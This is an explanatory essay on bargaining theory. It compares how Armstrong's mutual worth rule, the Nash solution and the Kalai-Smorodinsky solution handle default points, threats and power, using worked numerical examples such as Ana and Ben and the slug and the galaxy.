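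If we take the first of these as the default, the first driver already has 7 and could gain nothing more by controlling the second driver, so the first driver's gap is zero and the weight is undefined. If the drivers instead toss a coin to decide who goes straight, each has a default of 4.5 and a gap of 2.5. Their weights are equal, and they agree that both will swerve. But if the first driver wins the toss more than 80 percent of the time, that driver has over 4 times the other's weight, so they agree that the first will go straight and the second will swerve.

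### Threats

John Nash proposed another default in 1953. In his model, each player first commits to a threat, which is what that player will do if talks fail. The two threats determine the default point, and the players bargain from there. Players choose their threats for the effect on the bargain, so a threat can be something a player would hate to carry out.

Suppose Ana can commit to sabotaging Ben's work if they make no deal. This would lower Ben's default from 100 to 95 and her own from 10 to 9. Her gap grows to 41 and his to 15, so the ratio of his weight to hers falls from 4 to 41/15, or about 2.73. Plan 2's sum is now about 1.18 and Plan 3's is about 1.15, so they choose Plan 2, and Ana gets 30 instead of 18 without carrying out the sabotage.

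The threat helps Ana because it widens Ben's gap by 50 percent and her own by only 2.5 percent. She would still get Plan 2 if the threat lowered her default by any amount less than 5. Threats have less effect on a party whose gap is already wide. If the New Republic threatened to take the slug's only leaf, the slug's gap of about a billion leaves would widen by one.

Ben may be able to threaten Ana in return, for example with an action that would lower her default by 10 and his own by 1.

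| Who makes a threat | Ana's default | Ben's default | Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 100 | 4 | Plan 3 |
| Ana | 9 | 95 | 2.73 | Plan 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 99 | 4.55 | Plan 3 |
| Both | −1 | 94 | 3.19 | Plan 3 |

Ben's threat restores Plan 3, so two threats lead to the same plan as none. But if talks break down, Ana gets −1 and Ben gets 94, instead of the 10 and 100 they could have had.

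Restricted utopia points weaken threats. With lotteries, Ana's threat lowers the ratio by 17 percent, from 2.7 to 2.2, compared with 32 percent on the full-control scale. Ben would now accept deals that give him as little as 95, so Ana's best acceptable deal improves from about 35.9 to about 41.8. This widens her own gap and offsets part of what she gained by widening Ben's.

One argument for counting threats is that the ability to harm someone is a kind of power, and Armstrong wanted a scale that reflects power. But once talks have failed, Ana would rather have 10 than sabotage Ben and get 9, so unless she can commit to sabotage in advance, Ben has little reason to believe she will do it. A rule that rewards threats also gives agents a reason to spend resources on ways to harm each other.

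Armstrong wants to exclude threats. He uses the default to distinguish them from offers. A credible threat makes the status quo worse for the other party, and a credible offer makes it better. We can't use this distinction to find the default, because we need the default to apply it. Armstrong acknowledges this and says a deeper theory might derive the default from first principles or separate threats from promises in some other way.

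### Defaults that reward threats less

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier removes from the starting position whatever a party has gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that party. This excludes Ana's sabotage and also some harm that is not a threat. Suppose Ana's ordinary work pollutes Ben's well. If she works as she likes, she gets 10 and Ben gets 95. If she works carefully, she gets 9 and Ben gets 100. She would pollute the well even if she had no hope of a deal, so the Nash equilibrium default is 10 and 95, which includes the pollution. With this default, the ratio is 40/15, or about 2.67, and they choose Plan 2. Gauthier's baseline is 9 and 100, which gives a ratio of 4.1, and they choose Plan 3.

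Gauthier argues that people have little reason to keep a bargain that builds in earlier coercion, because they would drop it as soon as the coercion stopped. His baseline is harder to defend as an answer to Armstrong's question of what the powerful party would accept. Ana still prefers Plan 3 to no deal, but in another case the polluter could lose more from the correction than it gains from the deal.

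In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for a default that makes threats less profitable. Diffractor starts from the CoCo value, a solution for players who can pay each other money. The players choose the actions with the largest total payoff and split the surplus over the default equally. Each player then does best with a fallback action that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. Suppose you acquire an option that costs you nothing to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The other player's default payoff drops by $1,000, so a deal creates $1,000 more surplus, and you get half of it.

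Under Armstrong's rule, a threat may have no effect until the ratio of the weights crosses a threshold. If the sabotage lowers Ana's own utility by 1 point, the first 3.7 points of damage to Ben's default gain her nothing, but slightly more damage gains her 12.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, which requires that having more actions available never lowers a player's payoff. The game of Chicken is a counterexample, because a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well against any sensible opponent, who will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who can't help harming you unless paid, but refuse to pay someone who could choose not to harm you.

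The proposed replacement is a fallback in which each player does what is best for itself, given what the other does. This rules out Ana's sabotage but still allows her pollution. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the players can follow a shared random signal, like the coin in Chicken, as long as neither gains by disobeying it. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also one, and computers can find one efficiently, whereas Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The proposal leaves open which correlated equilibrium to use, and in Chicken that choice can determine who swerves.

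One commenter objects that an agent can choose its whole policy in advance, including what to do if talks fail. If a harsh fallback gets it better deals, such an agent has a reason to commit to that fallback, so the equilibrium test wrongly classifies its threat as a bluff. The commenter also suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the default point. That is hard to measure because nobody sees the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided, but one could look at negotiations that failed.

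Under the ROSE value, a later proposal from the same writer, giving each player a button that can destroy some of the others' utility doesn't change the payoffs, however strong the buttons are. The writer still suspects that it is not threat-proof enough. One reader raised the opposite worry, with the example of a baker who has a finished loaf and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. According to the reader, the ROSE value has Alice pay one cent, which does not cover the ingredients. Throwing the loaf away hurts Alice and does nothing for the baker, so an ordinary refusal to sell cheaply looks just like a threat. The reader suggests agreeing on a price before baking.

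A more modest approach limits how far a threat can lower the default. *Individual rationality and bargaining* (2007) proposes a new reference point for Nash's solution. No player should accept less than it could get by acting alone, or less than the minimum it gets in any agreement on the frontier. To apply this floor in Armstrong's method, suppose Ana could lower Ben's default to 70 by lowering her own by 1. Without the floor, the ratio would be 41/40 and they would choose Plan 1, which gives Ana 50 and Ben 88. With the floor, Ben's default stays at 88, the least he gets in any plan on the frontier. The ratio is then 41/22, or about 1.86, and they choose Plan 2. The floor doesn't affect the milder threat, which leaves Ben's default at 95.

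### Hypothetical agents in control

At the end of *Gains from trade*, Armstrong asks whether one could replace the default point. An agent's zero could instead be what it would get if someone with exactly opposite preferences controlled the other party's decisions. This would match how he sets the other end of the scale, the utopia point, where the other party's decisions serve the agent completely. The gap between the two points would measure the full difference the other party's decisions could make to the agent.

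Suppose again that Ana can sabotage Ben and that he can harm her only by refusing to cooperate. An agent opposed to Ben would sabotage him, so his zero is 95. An agent opposed to Ana would refuse every joint plan, so her zero is 10. The ratio is 40/15, or about 2.67, and they choose Plan 2.

With this zero, we don't have to predict what happens if talks fail. It also rewards the capacity for harm even more than Nash's threats do, because it ignores how inflicting the harm would affect the agent who does it. Ana might have to ruin herself to sabotage Ben, but an agent that wants only to hurt Ben would not care, so her weapon would give her as much weight as if using it did her no harm.

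Armstrong also suggests putting a randomly selected agent in control. A weapon would then count in proportion to how often random agents would use it. If these agents otherwise left Ben as well off as he is alone, Ana's possible sabotage would change the plan only if more than two thirds of them would carry it out. But the method requires a list of the agents who could be drawn and the probability of each, which the post does not give. On 31 July 2013 Armstrong published a follow-up, *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*.

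Some of these defaults depend on the agents' preferences, and others are set independently of them. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, points out that neither kind stops an agent from profiting by lying about its preferences. A list of who owns which goods at least stays the same when an agent lies, but an equilibrium or a hypothetical opponent's choice may change, because we calculate it from the preferences the agents report.

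### Defaults among moral theories

Sometimes nothing would happen if talks failed, because the talks are imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and treats the theories as parties to a bargain. They conclude that we simply have to pick a default that makes the method give satisfactory answers. They list three kinds:

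- Each theory gets its worst available outcome. They call this the anti-utopia point.
- A lottery picks one theory to decide everything, with each theory's chance equal to the person's confidence in it. They call this the random dictator point.
- The default comes from outside the theories, for example doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use these defaults with the Nash solution, but the first two also work with Armstrong's rule. The table compares them with the other candidate defaults for Ana and Ben when only Ana can make a threat.

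| Default point | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 | 100 | 4 | Plan 3 |
| Ana threatens sabotage | 9 | 95 | 2.73 | Plan 2 |
| Opposed agent in control | 10 | 95 | 2.67 | Plan 2 |
| Worst joint plan for each | 6 | 88 | 2 | Plan 2 |
| Coin toss for full control | 28 | 99 | 2 | Plan 2 |

Setting the zero at the worst outcome gives the weighting that Armstrong called silly, which scales each agent's utility from its worst outcome to its best. The coin toss gives the same ratio because Ana's favourite plan is Ben's least favourite and his is hers, so the toss puts each of them exactly halfway between worst and best. If the lottery favoured Ana by 3 to 1, the ratio would fall by two thirds, to about 0.67, and they would choose Plan 1. Thus, when two theories rank each other's favourites last, a random dictator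 default weights each theory by the person's confidence in it.

Researchers have also tried bargaining in a moral parliament, a model in which several worldviews decide together how to spend a budget. One researcher reported that the Nash solution was very sensitive to the choice of default, and that mutually acceptable bargains were often rare under plausible defaults. A worldview that is satisfied with the default gets disproportionate power. For example, anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, have little reason to bargain if the default is that humanity has no future. Some other worldview may be satisfied if the default is that things continue as they are.

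The researcher gives an example with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other mainly with what happens nearby. They must choose between options A and B, and the default is either the world's current course or the worst possible outcome. The last column adds the results under Armstrong's rule, with each worldview's better option as its utopia point.

| Default point | Gains from A | Gains from B | Nash product for A and B | Sum of scaled gains for A and B |
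|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current course | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 and 24 | 1.50 and 1.60 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | About 120,000 and 80,000 | 2.00 and 1.67 |

Both rules choose B if the default is the current course and A if the default is the worst outcome. Switching to the worst outcome widens the first worldview's gap from 4 to 10,004 but the second's only from 10 to 12, so the first worldview's preference for B over A hardly counts any more. The first worldview loses influence because it cares so much about avoiding a catastrophe that neither option would cause.

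The team began with a default that seems fair, in which each worldview gets its own share of the budget and spends it as it likes. But each worldview had projects that suited it so well that they all preferred this default to any compromise. When the default was a neutral zero, bargaining produced compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred to spend their own share. Armstrong's rule would not choose a compromise under the first default either, because every worldview's scaled gain would be negative, making the sum lower than the default's sum of 0.

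## What the weights measure: control, dependence and indifference

Once the agents have settled on a default and a list of joint plans, these determine their weights. Armstrong claims that the weights reflect relative power. But an agent's gap can be small because it already has nearly everything, because it cares little about what the other has, or because a little more would satisfy it. Having nearly everything is a kind of power, but caring little or being easy to satisfy is less obviously one.

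### From decisions to a unit of utility

*Gains from trade* starts with two agents who are likely to meet again but don't know how often or in what circumstances. Armstrong thinks they should merge their utility functions once instead of bargaining over each trade. Each then offers the other access to its later decisions, and any exchange of goods follows from that.

Armstrong calls power a nebulous concept, and Ana and Ben may disagree about how much each of them has. But an agent can exercise power only through its decisions, and would have none if it could not change any of them. So if Ana can say how much complete control over Ben's decisions would be worth to her, she has put a value on his power without defining it.

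This gives each agent a unit but does not show that the two units should count equally. One could defend counting them equally as an even swap, because each agent offers the other all of its decisions. But a galaxy's decisions and a slug's are very different things to offer, and the weights are so unequal because the convention counts them equally.

### The slug and the galaxy in numbers

Suppose the New Republic has 1,000,000 leaves, the slug has 1, and each party's utility is the number of leaves it has. The Republic's gap is then 1 and the slug's is 1,000,000, so the Republic has a million times the slug's weight. The sum of scaled utilities is largest if the Republic takes the slug's leaf, because the Republic gains 1 on the scaled measure and the slug loses 0.000001.

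The figure of a million depends on measuring both utilities in leaves. Armstrong also describes the scale in terms of how much each party would give up to control the other. To make this precise, suppose a party can stake one of its own leaves on a gamble to win that control. The Republic would accept if its chance of winning were above 1/2, since it stands to win as much as it risks. The slug would accept any chance above 1 in 1,000,001. These thresholds stay the same however we write the utility functions.

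Now suppose only the slug's taste changes. Its own leaf is still worth 1 to it, but all the Republic's leaves together are worth just 0.001. The slug's gap is now 0.001, so its weight is 1,000 times the Republic's. It would stake its leaf only for a chance above 99.9 percent of winning all the Republic's leaves. If the Republic took the slug's leaf, the weighted sum would be 1 − 1,000, or −999, so the slug keeps it. The Republic still has all its fleets, and the slug can do no more than before.

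The next table changes one thing at a time. Throughout, the slug's own leaf is worth 1 to it, the Republic's gap is 1, and the parties can divide leaves.

| Change from the original case | Slug's gap | Slug's weight divided by the Republic's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | The Republic takes the slug's leaf |
| The Republic has only 1,000 leaves | 1,000 | 0.001 | The Republic takes the slug's leaf |
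| The Republic's leaves are worth 0.001 in total to the slug | 0.001 | 1,000 | No leaf changes hands |
| The slug is full after 1.5 leaves | 0.5 | 2 | The Republic gives the slug half a leaf |

The weight thus measures how little an agent needs from the other. It depends partly on what the other agent can do, so the slug's weight rises when the Republic is poorer. It also depends on the slug's preferences, specifically how much the slug cares about what the Republic has and how soon it is satisfied.

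Caring little protects the slug's own leaf, because losing it then counts for much more than any possible gain. But it doesn't get the slug anything from the Republic. If the slug had nothing to lose, caring a thousand times less about every possible gain would make no difference, because its gains and its gap would shrink by the same factor.

The slug can benefit from being easy to satisfy. Half a leaf takes it to its utopia point, a scaled gain of 1, while the Republic's scaled loss is only 0.5. The Republic will never give up more than one leaf this way, however large the slug's weight, because the slug's scaled gain cannot exceed 1.

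### The objection from indifference

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a slug that cares about its own leaf and hardly at all about the rest of the galaxy. If the slug is even more self-centred than the Republic, its preferences get the larger weight. The commenter thought that many people have preferences roughly like this, and that agents might adopt them on purpose. Armstrong replied that a party that can gain little can also lose little, and that beyond this we cannot say whose preferences will win. His point limits what an indifferent party can extract, but it does not make the weights a measure of power.

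Another commenter doubted that such a slug could exist, arguing that an animal shaped by natural selection would gain far more expected offspring from a galaxy of leaves than it would lose by dying. This objection works only if the slug's utility matches its reproductive success, and reproductive success is a poor guide to what people want.

The problem also arises when agents start with equal resources. In a third commenter's example, Alice and Bob each own 1 unit of a resource. Alice's utility is the number of units she has. Bob's is the same up to 1 unit, but each unit beyond that adds only 1/9, and he gains nothing beyond 1.9 units. Alice's gap is 1 and Bob's is 0.1, so his weight is 10 times hers. Moving a small amount from Alice to Bob therefore adds 10/9 as much to the weighted sum as it takes away. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, even though extra units do less for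 him.

Armstrong answered that the cause is Bob's low utopia point and that Alice could benefit similarly. Suppose her utility jumps to 2 at 1.05 units and stays there. Her gap is still 1, so the weights are unchanged, but now she gets 1.05 units and Bob gets 0.95. The extra 0.05 takes Alice to her utopia point and lowers Bob's utility by only half his gap. The same pair of weights can therefore favour either party, depending on where the large gains are.

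Being easy to satisfy can also be a disadvantage. In the tariff negotiation described by Kıbrıs, suppose the country's utility changes from *t* to √*t*, so that a low tariff already gives it much of what it wants. The tariff under the Nash solution then falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Kıbrıs reports that in two-party bargaining, under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better if its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Maximizing the sum of scaled gains gives an even lower tariff, 1/4. No outcome here is worse for the country than the default, so its utility function cannot give it the protection that the indifferent slug gets.

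Peitler gives a simple example of what we lose by rescaling. Two agents bargain over an item that one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the agent who values it more. But if neither gets the item without a deal, each agent's gap is the item's full value to that agent. Rescaling therefore gives the second agent twice the weight per dollar, which makes the scaled gains equal, so the rule doesn't favor either agent.

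Any rule that ignores the units of utility has this problem, and has to treat the case as if both agents valued the item at $50. Peitler therefore suggests adding utilities when their units carry information, as when utility is measured by willingness to pay. The case of the indifferent slug looks like a mistake for a similar reason. The method assumes that the two parties' utilities can't be compared, but we measured both in leaves, which makes them look comparable.

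### Power as dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives an account of power that fits Armstrong's scale surprisingly well. He argues that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so "X has power" is an empty statement until we add over whom. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

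*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can help B get, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson leaves the exact formula open because he thinks how the two factors combine is an empirical question.

Emerson illustrates this with two children who are equally keen to play together and have no other playmates. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only the first. The first child now depends less on the second, and he predicts that the first will slowly come to dominate their games, even though neither has become stronger or more skilled.

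The gap between Ana's default and her utopia point reflects both of Emerson's factors. Her default depends on her alternatives to Ben, and her utopia point depends on how much she wants what he can do for her. If she depends heavily on him, her weight is small.

A commenter's example shows how an agent's alternatives affect its weight. Alice and Bob can find a treasure together. Alone, Bob could find a third of its value and Alice could find nothing. The gap is therefore two thirds of the treasure's value to Bob and all of its value to Alice. On the common scale, Alice gets an object only if its share of the treasure's value is at least 1.5 times as large for her as for him. Armstrong pointed out that this factor would be close to 1 if the treasure were large compared with what Bob could find alone.

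Emerson also treats losing interest as a way to escape someone's power. An unequal relation becomes more equal if the weaker party wants less from the stronger or can get it elsewhere. The same happens if the stronger party comes to want more from the weaker or loses its own alternatives. A child who no longer cares much about playing together is harder to order around. The indifferent slug fits this view, because the Republic has little to offer it and therefore little hold over it.

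But Emerson treats each side's power over the other as a separate quantity, while Armstrong's scale combines the two. When the slug loses interest in the Republic's leaves, the Republic has less power over the slug, but the slug gains no power over the Republic. Emerson also separates how equal a relation is from how strong it is. Two people who need each other desperately and two casual friends can both be in balance, although the desperate pair have far more control over each other. Armstrong's method removes this difference by setting every gap to 1.

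Emerson's idea of dependence also includes what the other party could take away. The slug wants to keep its leaf, and if the Republic could seize the leaf, the slug depends on the Republic's restraint. The gap leaves this out because it measures only what a party could gain over the default. Suppose we instead set the slug's zero at the outcome an opponent in control of the Republic would leave it with, which is no leaf. The slug's gap is then 1.001 and the Republic's is still 1. If the Republic takes the leaf, it gains 1 and the slug loses about 0.999, so the sum is now slightly larger. The slug's indifference to further gains therefore protects its leaf only if the default already includes the leaf.

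### Whether the Nash solution ignores power

Armstrong says that the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the gains over the default, "has no concept of relative power". He says the solution would not change even if one player had no decisions to make.

This is hard to reconcile with how the two rules work. Kıbrıs explains that a standard bargaining rule uses only the feasible set and the default, so two negotiations that share both have the same solution, even if they differ in other ways. He notes that critics object to this, but it is true of every rule in his survey. It is also true of Armstrong's rule, because his utopia points are the agents' best outcomes in the feasible set, however the agents divide control.

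The division of control affects the default instead. If Ben had no decisions to make, Ana could carry out Plan 1 without him, so the default would be 50 for her and 88 for him rather than 10 and 100. No other plan gives Ana as much as 50, so the Nash solution is Plan 1. Her gap on Armstrong's scale is zero, because Ben has nothing to offer her. If we keep the default at 10 and 100 even though Ana controls everything, neither the Nash solution nor the mutual worth solution changes.

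Armstrong is right about one kind of power, which is wealth. In the earlier slug case, the Republic has a billion leaves and would give up to 1,000 of them for the slug's special leaf. If it pays *t* leaves, it gains 1,000 − *t* and the slug gains *t* − 1. The product of these gains is largest at a price of 500.5 leaves. The price would be the same if the Republic had only 2,000 leaves, so the rest of its wealth has no effect. On the full-control scale, however, that wealth widens the slug's gap, and the Republic gets the leaf for nothing.

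Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which power clearly affects the Nash solution. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Whoever wins a struggle for control will decide, and each side has a utility of 100 for winning and 0 for losing. Tomasik measures power as the chance of winning, so without a compromise each side's expected utility is 100 times its power.

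Compromise can do better, because the ecologists care less about insects than about large animals and might accept robot wildlife that doesn't suffer. In Tomasik's numerical version, if the animal welfarists get utility *a*, the ecologists can get up to 100 − *a*²/100. The table applies three rules to this frontier, with the animal welfarists' utility first in each pair.

| Rule | Equal chances of winning | Ecologists win with probability 0.8 |
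|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| Nash | 60.8 and 63.1 | 33.3 and 88.9 |
| Relative utilitarian | 60.4 and 63.6 | 32.4 and 89.5 |
| Mutual worth | 50 and 75 | 12.5 and 98.4 |

All three rules respond strongly to power through the default. The mutual worth solution responds most strongly and gives the animal welfarists less than they could expect from fighting. The relative utilitarian solution, which uses restricted utopia points, is close to the Nash solution.

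In a struggle like this, Armstrong's weights match Tomasik's measure of power exactly. A side's gap is the difference between certain victory and its present chance of victory, which with two sides equals the other side's chance. If the ecologists win with probability 0.8, their gap is 20 and the animal welfarists' gap is 80, so the ecologists have 4 times the weight. The match depends on each side getting nothing if it loses. When the sides share some aims, their gaps also reflect how much of the loser's aims the winner would fulfil.

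### Rules that state power as a number

Economists can also leave the scale alone and add power as a separate number. The asymmetric Nash solution, which Kıbrıs describes, gives each agent a bargaining power between 0 and 1, with the powers adding up to 1. With powers *p* and 1 − *p*, it chooses the outcome in which nobody falls below the default and which has the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*).

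It satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, which requires equal results in a symmetric problem. If two agents divide a sum of money, value each dollar equally and get nothing without a deal, each agent's share equals its power. For Ana and Ben without lotteries, it selects Plan 2 when their powers are equal, and Plan 3 only when Ben's power is above about 0.61.

Peitler gives axioms for a similar version of the relative utilitarian solution, which multiplies each agent's scaled gain by a stated weight. Ana and Ben would switch from Plan 2 to Plan 3 if Ben's stated weight were more than 1.35 times Ana's. Stating the weights separates the common scale from any judgement about power, whereas Armstrong uses the gap for both. Whoever sets the weights must then decide openly whether power should count at all.

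The agents still need to know where the weights come from. Gerchak (2015), in *On the non-symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, writes that researchers have added weights to the Nash solution to reflect differences in power, but considers the implications poorly understood.

One possible source is patience. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies games in which two parties take turns making offers. In one model, the parties have a reason to settle because they dislike delay, and in the other, because talks may break down. In both, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as that reason becomes very weak.

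The more patient party gets a larger share. Suppose two parties are dividing a sum of money, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent for one party and 4 percent for the other. Each accepts an offer that is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. The more patient party then gets about 80 percent whoever goes first, as in the asymmetric Nash solution with a power of 0.8. Here too, the party that needs the deal less does better, although its advantage depends on how well it can wait, not on how much it could gain.

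Other models derive a party's power from what it can do. In Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), either party can try to impose a settlement by legal, military or political means, but loses something by trying. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, study bargainers who can destroy feasible outcomes. The economist József Sákovics and a co-author start from how a conflict would turn out for any set of feasible outcomes. They then build the agreement from a sequence of partial agreements, each depending on the parties' relative power.

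Tomasik considers a more direct way to combine power and values. He represents each faction's values as an arrow, with its direction set by what the faction wants and its length by the faction's power, and then adds the arrows. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips and another, with half as much power, wants only staples. The combined arrow has two units of paperclips for every unit of staples, so paperclips get two thirds of the resources.

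If the default is a fight in which the paperclip faction wins with probability 2/3, Armstrong's rule also gives paperclips twice the weight of staples. But maximising the weighted sum would then put all the resources into paperclips, rather than two thirds of them, because each unit spent on paperclips counts for twice as much.

Tomasik then gives the staple faction a design that holds paperclips inside its staples. The faction would not add them without a deal, so it can demand more than a third of the resources in return. Suppose the filled staples contain 80 percent as many paperclips as the same resources would produce if spent only on paperclips. Under Armstrong's rule, a unit of resources spent on filled staples counts for 2 × 0.8 + 1, or 2.6, compared with 2 for plain paperclips, so all the resources go into filled staples. The weaker faction reaches its utopia, and the stronger one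 gets 80 percent of the most it could have, instead of the 67 percent it could expect from a fight.

Stating power as a number also makes it easy to count the same advantage twice. When the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the ordinary Nash solution gives the animal welfarists 33.3. If we also give the ecologists a bargaining power of 0.8 because they are likely to win, the animal welfarists get only 26.2. The default already reflects the ecologists' strength, so giving them more weight needs a separate reason, such as their greater patience.

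## Whether to add, equalise or multiply the scaled gains

After putting their gains on a common scale, Ana and Ben still have to decide how to combine them to choose a plan. Armstrong adds the scaled gains. The agents could instead insist that both get the same scaled gain, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, or multiply their gains, which leads to the Nash solution.

### Three deals from the same frontier

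Adding the scaled gains selects Plan 3, with 18 for Ana and 109 for Ben.

To equalise the scaled gains, we can plot Ana's and Ben's utilities and draw a straight line from the default, (10, 100), towards (50, 110), where both would reach their utopias. No plan reaches that point, so the line leaves the feasible set on the way. It leaves halfway, at Plan 2, which gives Ana 30 and Ben 105, a scaled gain of 0.5 each.

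The Nash solution has the largest product of gains among the outcomes that leave nobody below the default. Without that condition, an outcome in which both agents lose could be chosen, because two losses also have a positive product. Plan 2 has a product of 20 × 5 = 100, and Plan 3 has 8 × 9 = 72. Some lotteries between them have a higher product than either plan. If Plan 3 has probability *q*, Ana's expected gain is 20 − 12*q* and Ben's is 5 + 4*q*. The product is 100 + 20*q* − 48*q*², which is largest when *q* is 5/24. Ana's expected utility is then 27.5 and Ben's is about 105.8.

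Scaling the gains would divide every product by the same number, 40 × 10, so the Nash solution doesn't need utopia points. The other two rules do, so the next table shows their results, with lotteries allowed, for both full-control and restricted utopia points.

| Rule | Full-control scale | Restricted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 18 and 109 | 30 and 105 |
| Largest product | 27.5 and 105.8 | 27.5 and 105.8 |
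| Equal scaled gains | 30 and 105 | 26.5 and 106.2 |

Ana prefers the equal share to the sum on the full-control scale, but the reverse on the restricted scale. The product lies between the two on both scales.

The three rules belong to one family, as the economist Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, explains. For scaled gains *x* and *y*, choose the outcome with the largest value of

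((*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)/2)^(1/*r*).

If *r* is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, so maximising it is the same as maximising the sum. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of *xy*, and maximising that gives the Nash solution. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the smaller of the two gains, and maximising that gives the equal share. On the full-control scale, Ana's utility is 18 when *r* is 1, 25 when *r* is 1/2, 27.5 when *r* is 0 and about 28.8 when *r* is −1, and it approaches 30 as *r* falls further. Lowering *r* gives more priority to the agent with the smaller scaled gain.

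### What a better utopia does for an agent

The rules differ most in how they respond when the gap between an agent's default and utopia points widens. When Ana and Ben discovered Plan 5, which gives Ana 210 and Ben 0, the plan with the highest sum of scaled gains changed from Plan 3 to Plan 4, which left Ana with 6. Equalising the scaled gains shifts the outcome in Ana's favour instead. Her wider gap means she needs a gain of 20 to match each gain of 1 for Ben, so they choose a lottery between Plan 2 and Plan 5 that gives her about 36.3 and him about 101.3. The Nash solution, which multiplies the gains, still gives Ana 27.5 and Ben 105.8.

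The same thing happens when the New Republic bargains for the slug's special leaf, for which it would give up to 1,000 of its own. It gives nothing under the sum and 500.5 leaves under the Nash solution. With equal scaled gains it gives about 999.999, because the slug's gap is a million times as wide as the Republic's, so the slug must gain almost everything before its scaled gain equals the Republic's. A richer Republic would give even more.

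An agent with a wide gap between its default and utopia points gets less weight when the agents add their scaled gains, but a larger gain when they equalise them. Armstrong's scale favours the powerful party only when the agents add. Equalising the scaled gains with the same utopia points favours the party that depends more on the other.

Treutlein notes that people call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fairer than Nash's because an agent with a better ideal outcome ends up better off. He disagrees with this idea of fairness because he thinks splitting gains equally makes sense only if the parties have a common currency, such as money, that is worth the same to both. Scaled gains are not measured in such a currency.

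### The weights behind the product

A product of utilities has a simple interpretation in percentages, although Armstrong complains in *Gains from trade* that it "makes no intrinsic sense at all". Suppose Ana and Ben start at Plan 2 and consider a 1 percent chance of Plan 3 instead. Ana loses 0.12, or 0.6 percent of her gain of 20, and Ben gets another 0.04, or 0.8 percent of his gain of 5. The product increases because Ben's percentage gain is larger than Ana's percentage loss. As they raise the chance of Plan 3, each further 1 percent takes a larger percentage of Ana's gain and adds a smaller percentage to Ben's. They stop when the chance reaches 5/24, where another 1 percent would reduce her gain and increase his by the same proportion, about 0.69 percent.

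Suppose Ana gains *G* and Ben gains *H* at the Nash solution. Small changes of *a* and *b* in their gains change the product by a proportion of about *a*/*G* + *b*/*H*. No small feasible change makes this sum positive, and because the feasible set is convex, no large one does either. The Nash solution therefore maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 1/*G* for Ana and 1/*H* for Ben.

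For Ana and Ben, the divisors are 17.5 and about 5.83, so Ben's weight is 3 times Ana's. At exactly this ratio, Plans 2 and 3 tie, as do all the lotteries between them, so the agents could not use the weights alone to choose a lottery.

The sum and the product thus both weight each agent's utility by one divided by a gain. Armstrong uses the largest gain the agent could have, and Nash's rule uses the gain the agent receives. Ana and Ben can find Armstrong's weights before they choose a plan, but they need the Nash solution to find Nash's weights.

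Nash's weights divide each agent's gain by what that agent gains at the Nash solution. On this scale, both agents gain 1 at the solution, and the sum of their gains is as large as possible. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits this result to Lloyd Shapley. In 1969 Shapley showed that, among rules unaffected by the choice of units, only the Nash solution always has some scale on which the gains are equal and their sum is as large as possible.

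This explains why the product came between the sum and the equal share in both columns of the table. On the full-control scale, the Nash solution gives Ben a scaled gain of 0.58 and Ana 0.44. The product weights each scaled gain by its reciprocal, so it puts less weight on Ben's than on Ana's. Adding the gains with equal weights would move the outcome towards Ben, and equalising them would move it towards Ana. The same reasoning works on any scale for two agents, but it can fail for three.

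Rachmilevitch argued in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015) that the Nash solution is closer to maximising the sum than to equalising the gains. By the measure of closeness in his 2023 paper, it can be closer to either. For Ana and Ben, 27.5 is closer to the equal share on both scales if we measure by Ana's utility.

### Arguments for each rule

The best argument for the sum is that it allows one agent to lose if the other gains more. In moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3, Ana loses 0.3 on the full-control scale and Ben gains 0.4. Pivato notes that the equal share rules out such trades even when the benefit exceeds the loss. The argument requires 0.3 for Ana to be comparable to 0.3 for Ben, an assumption that the scale relies on but does not establish.

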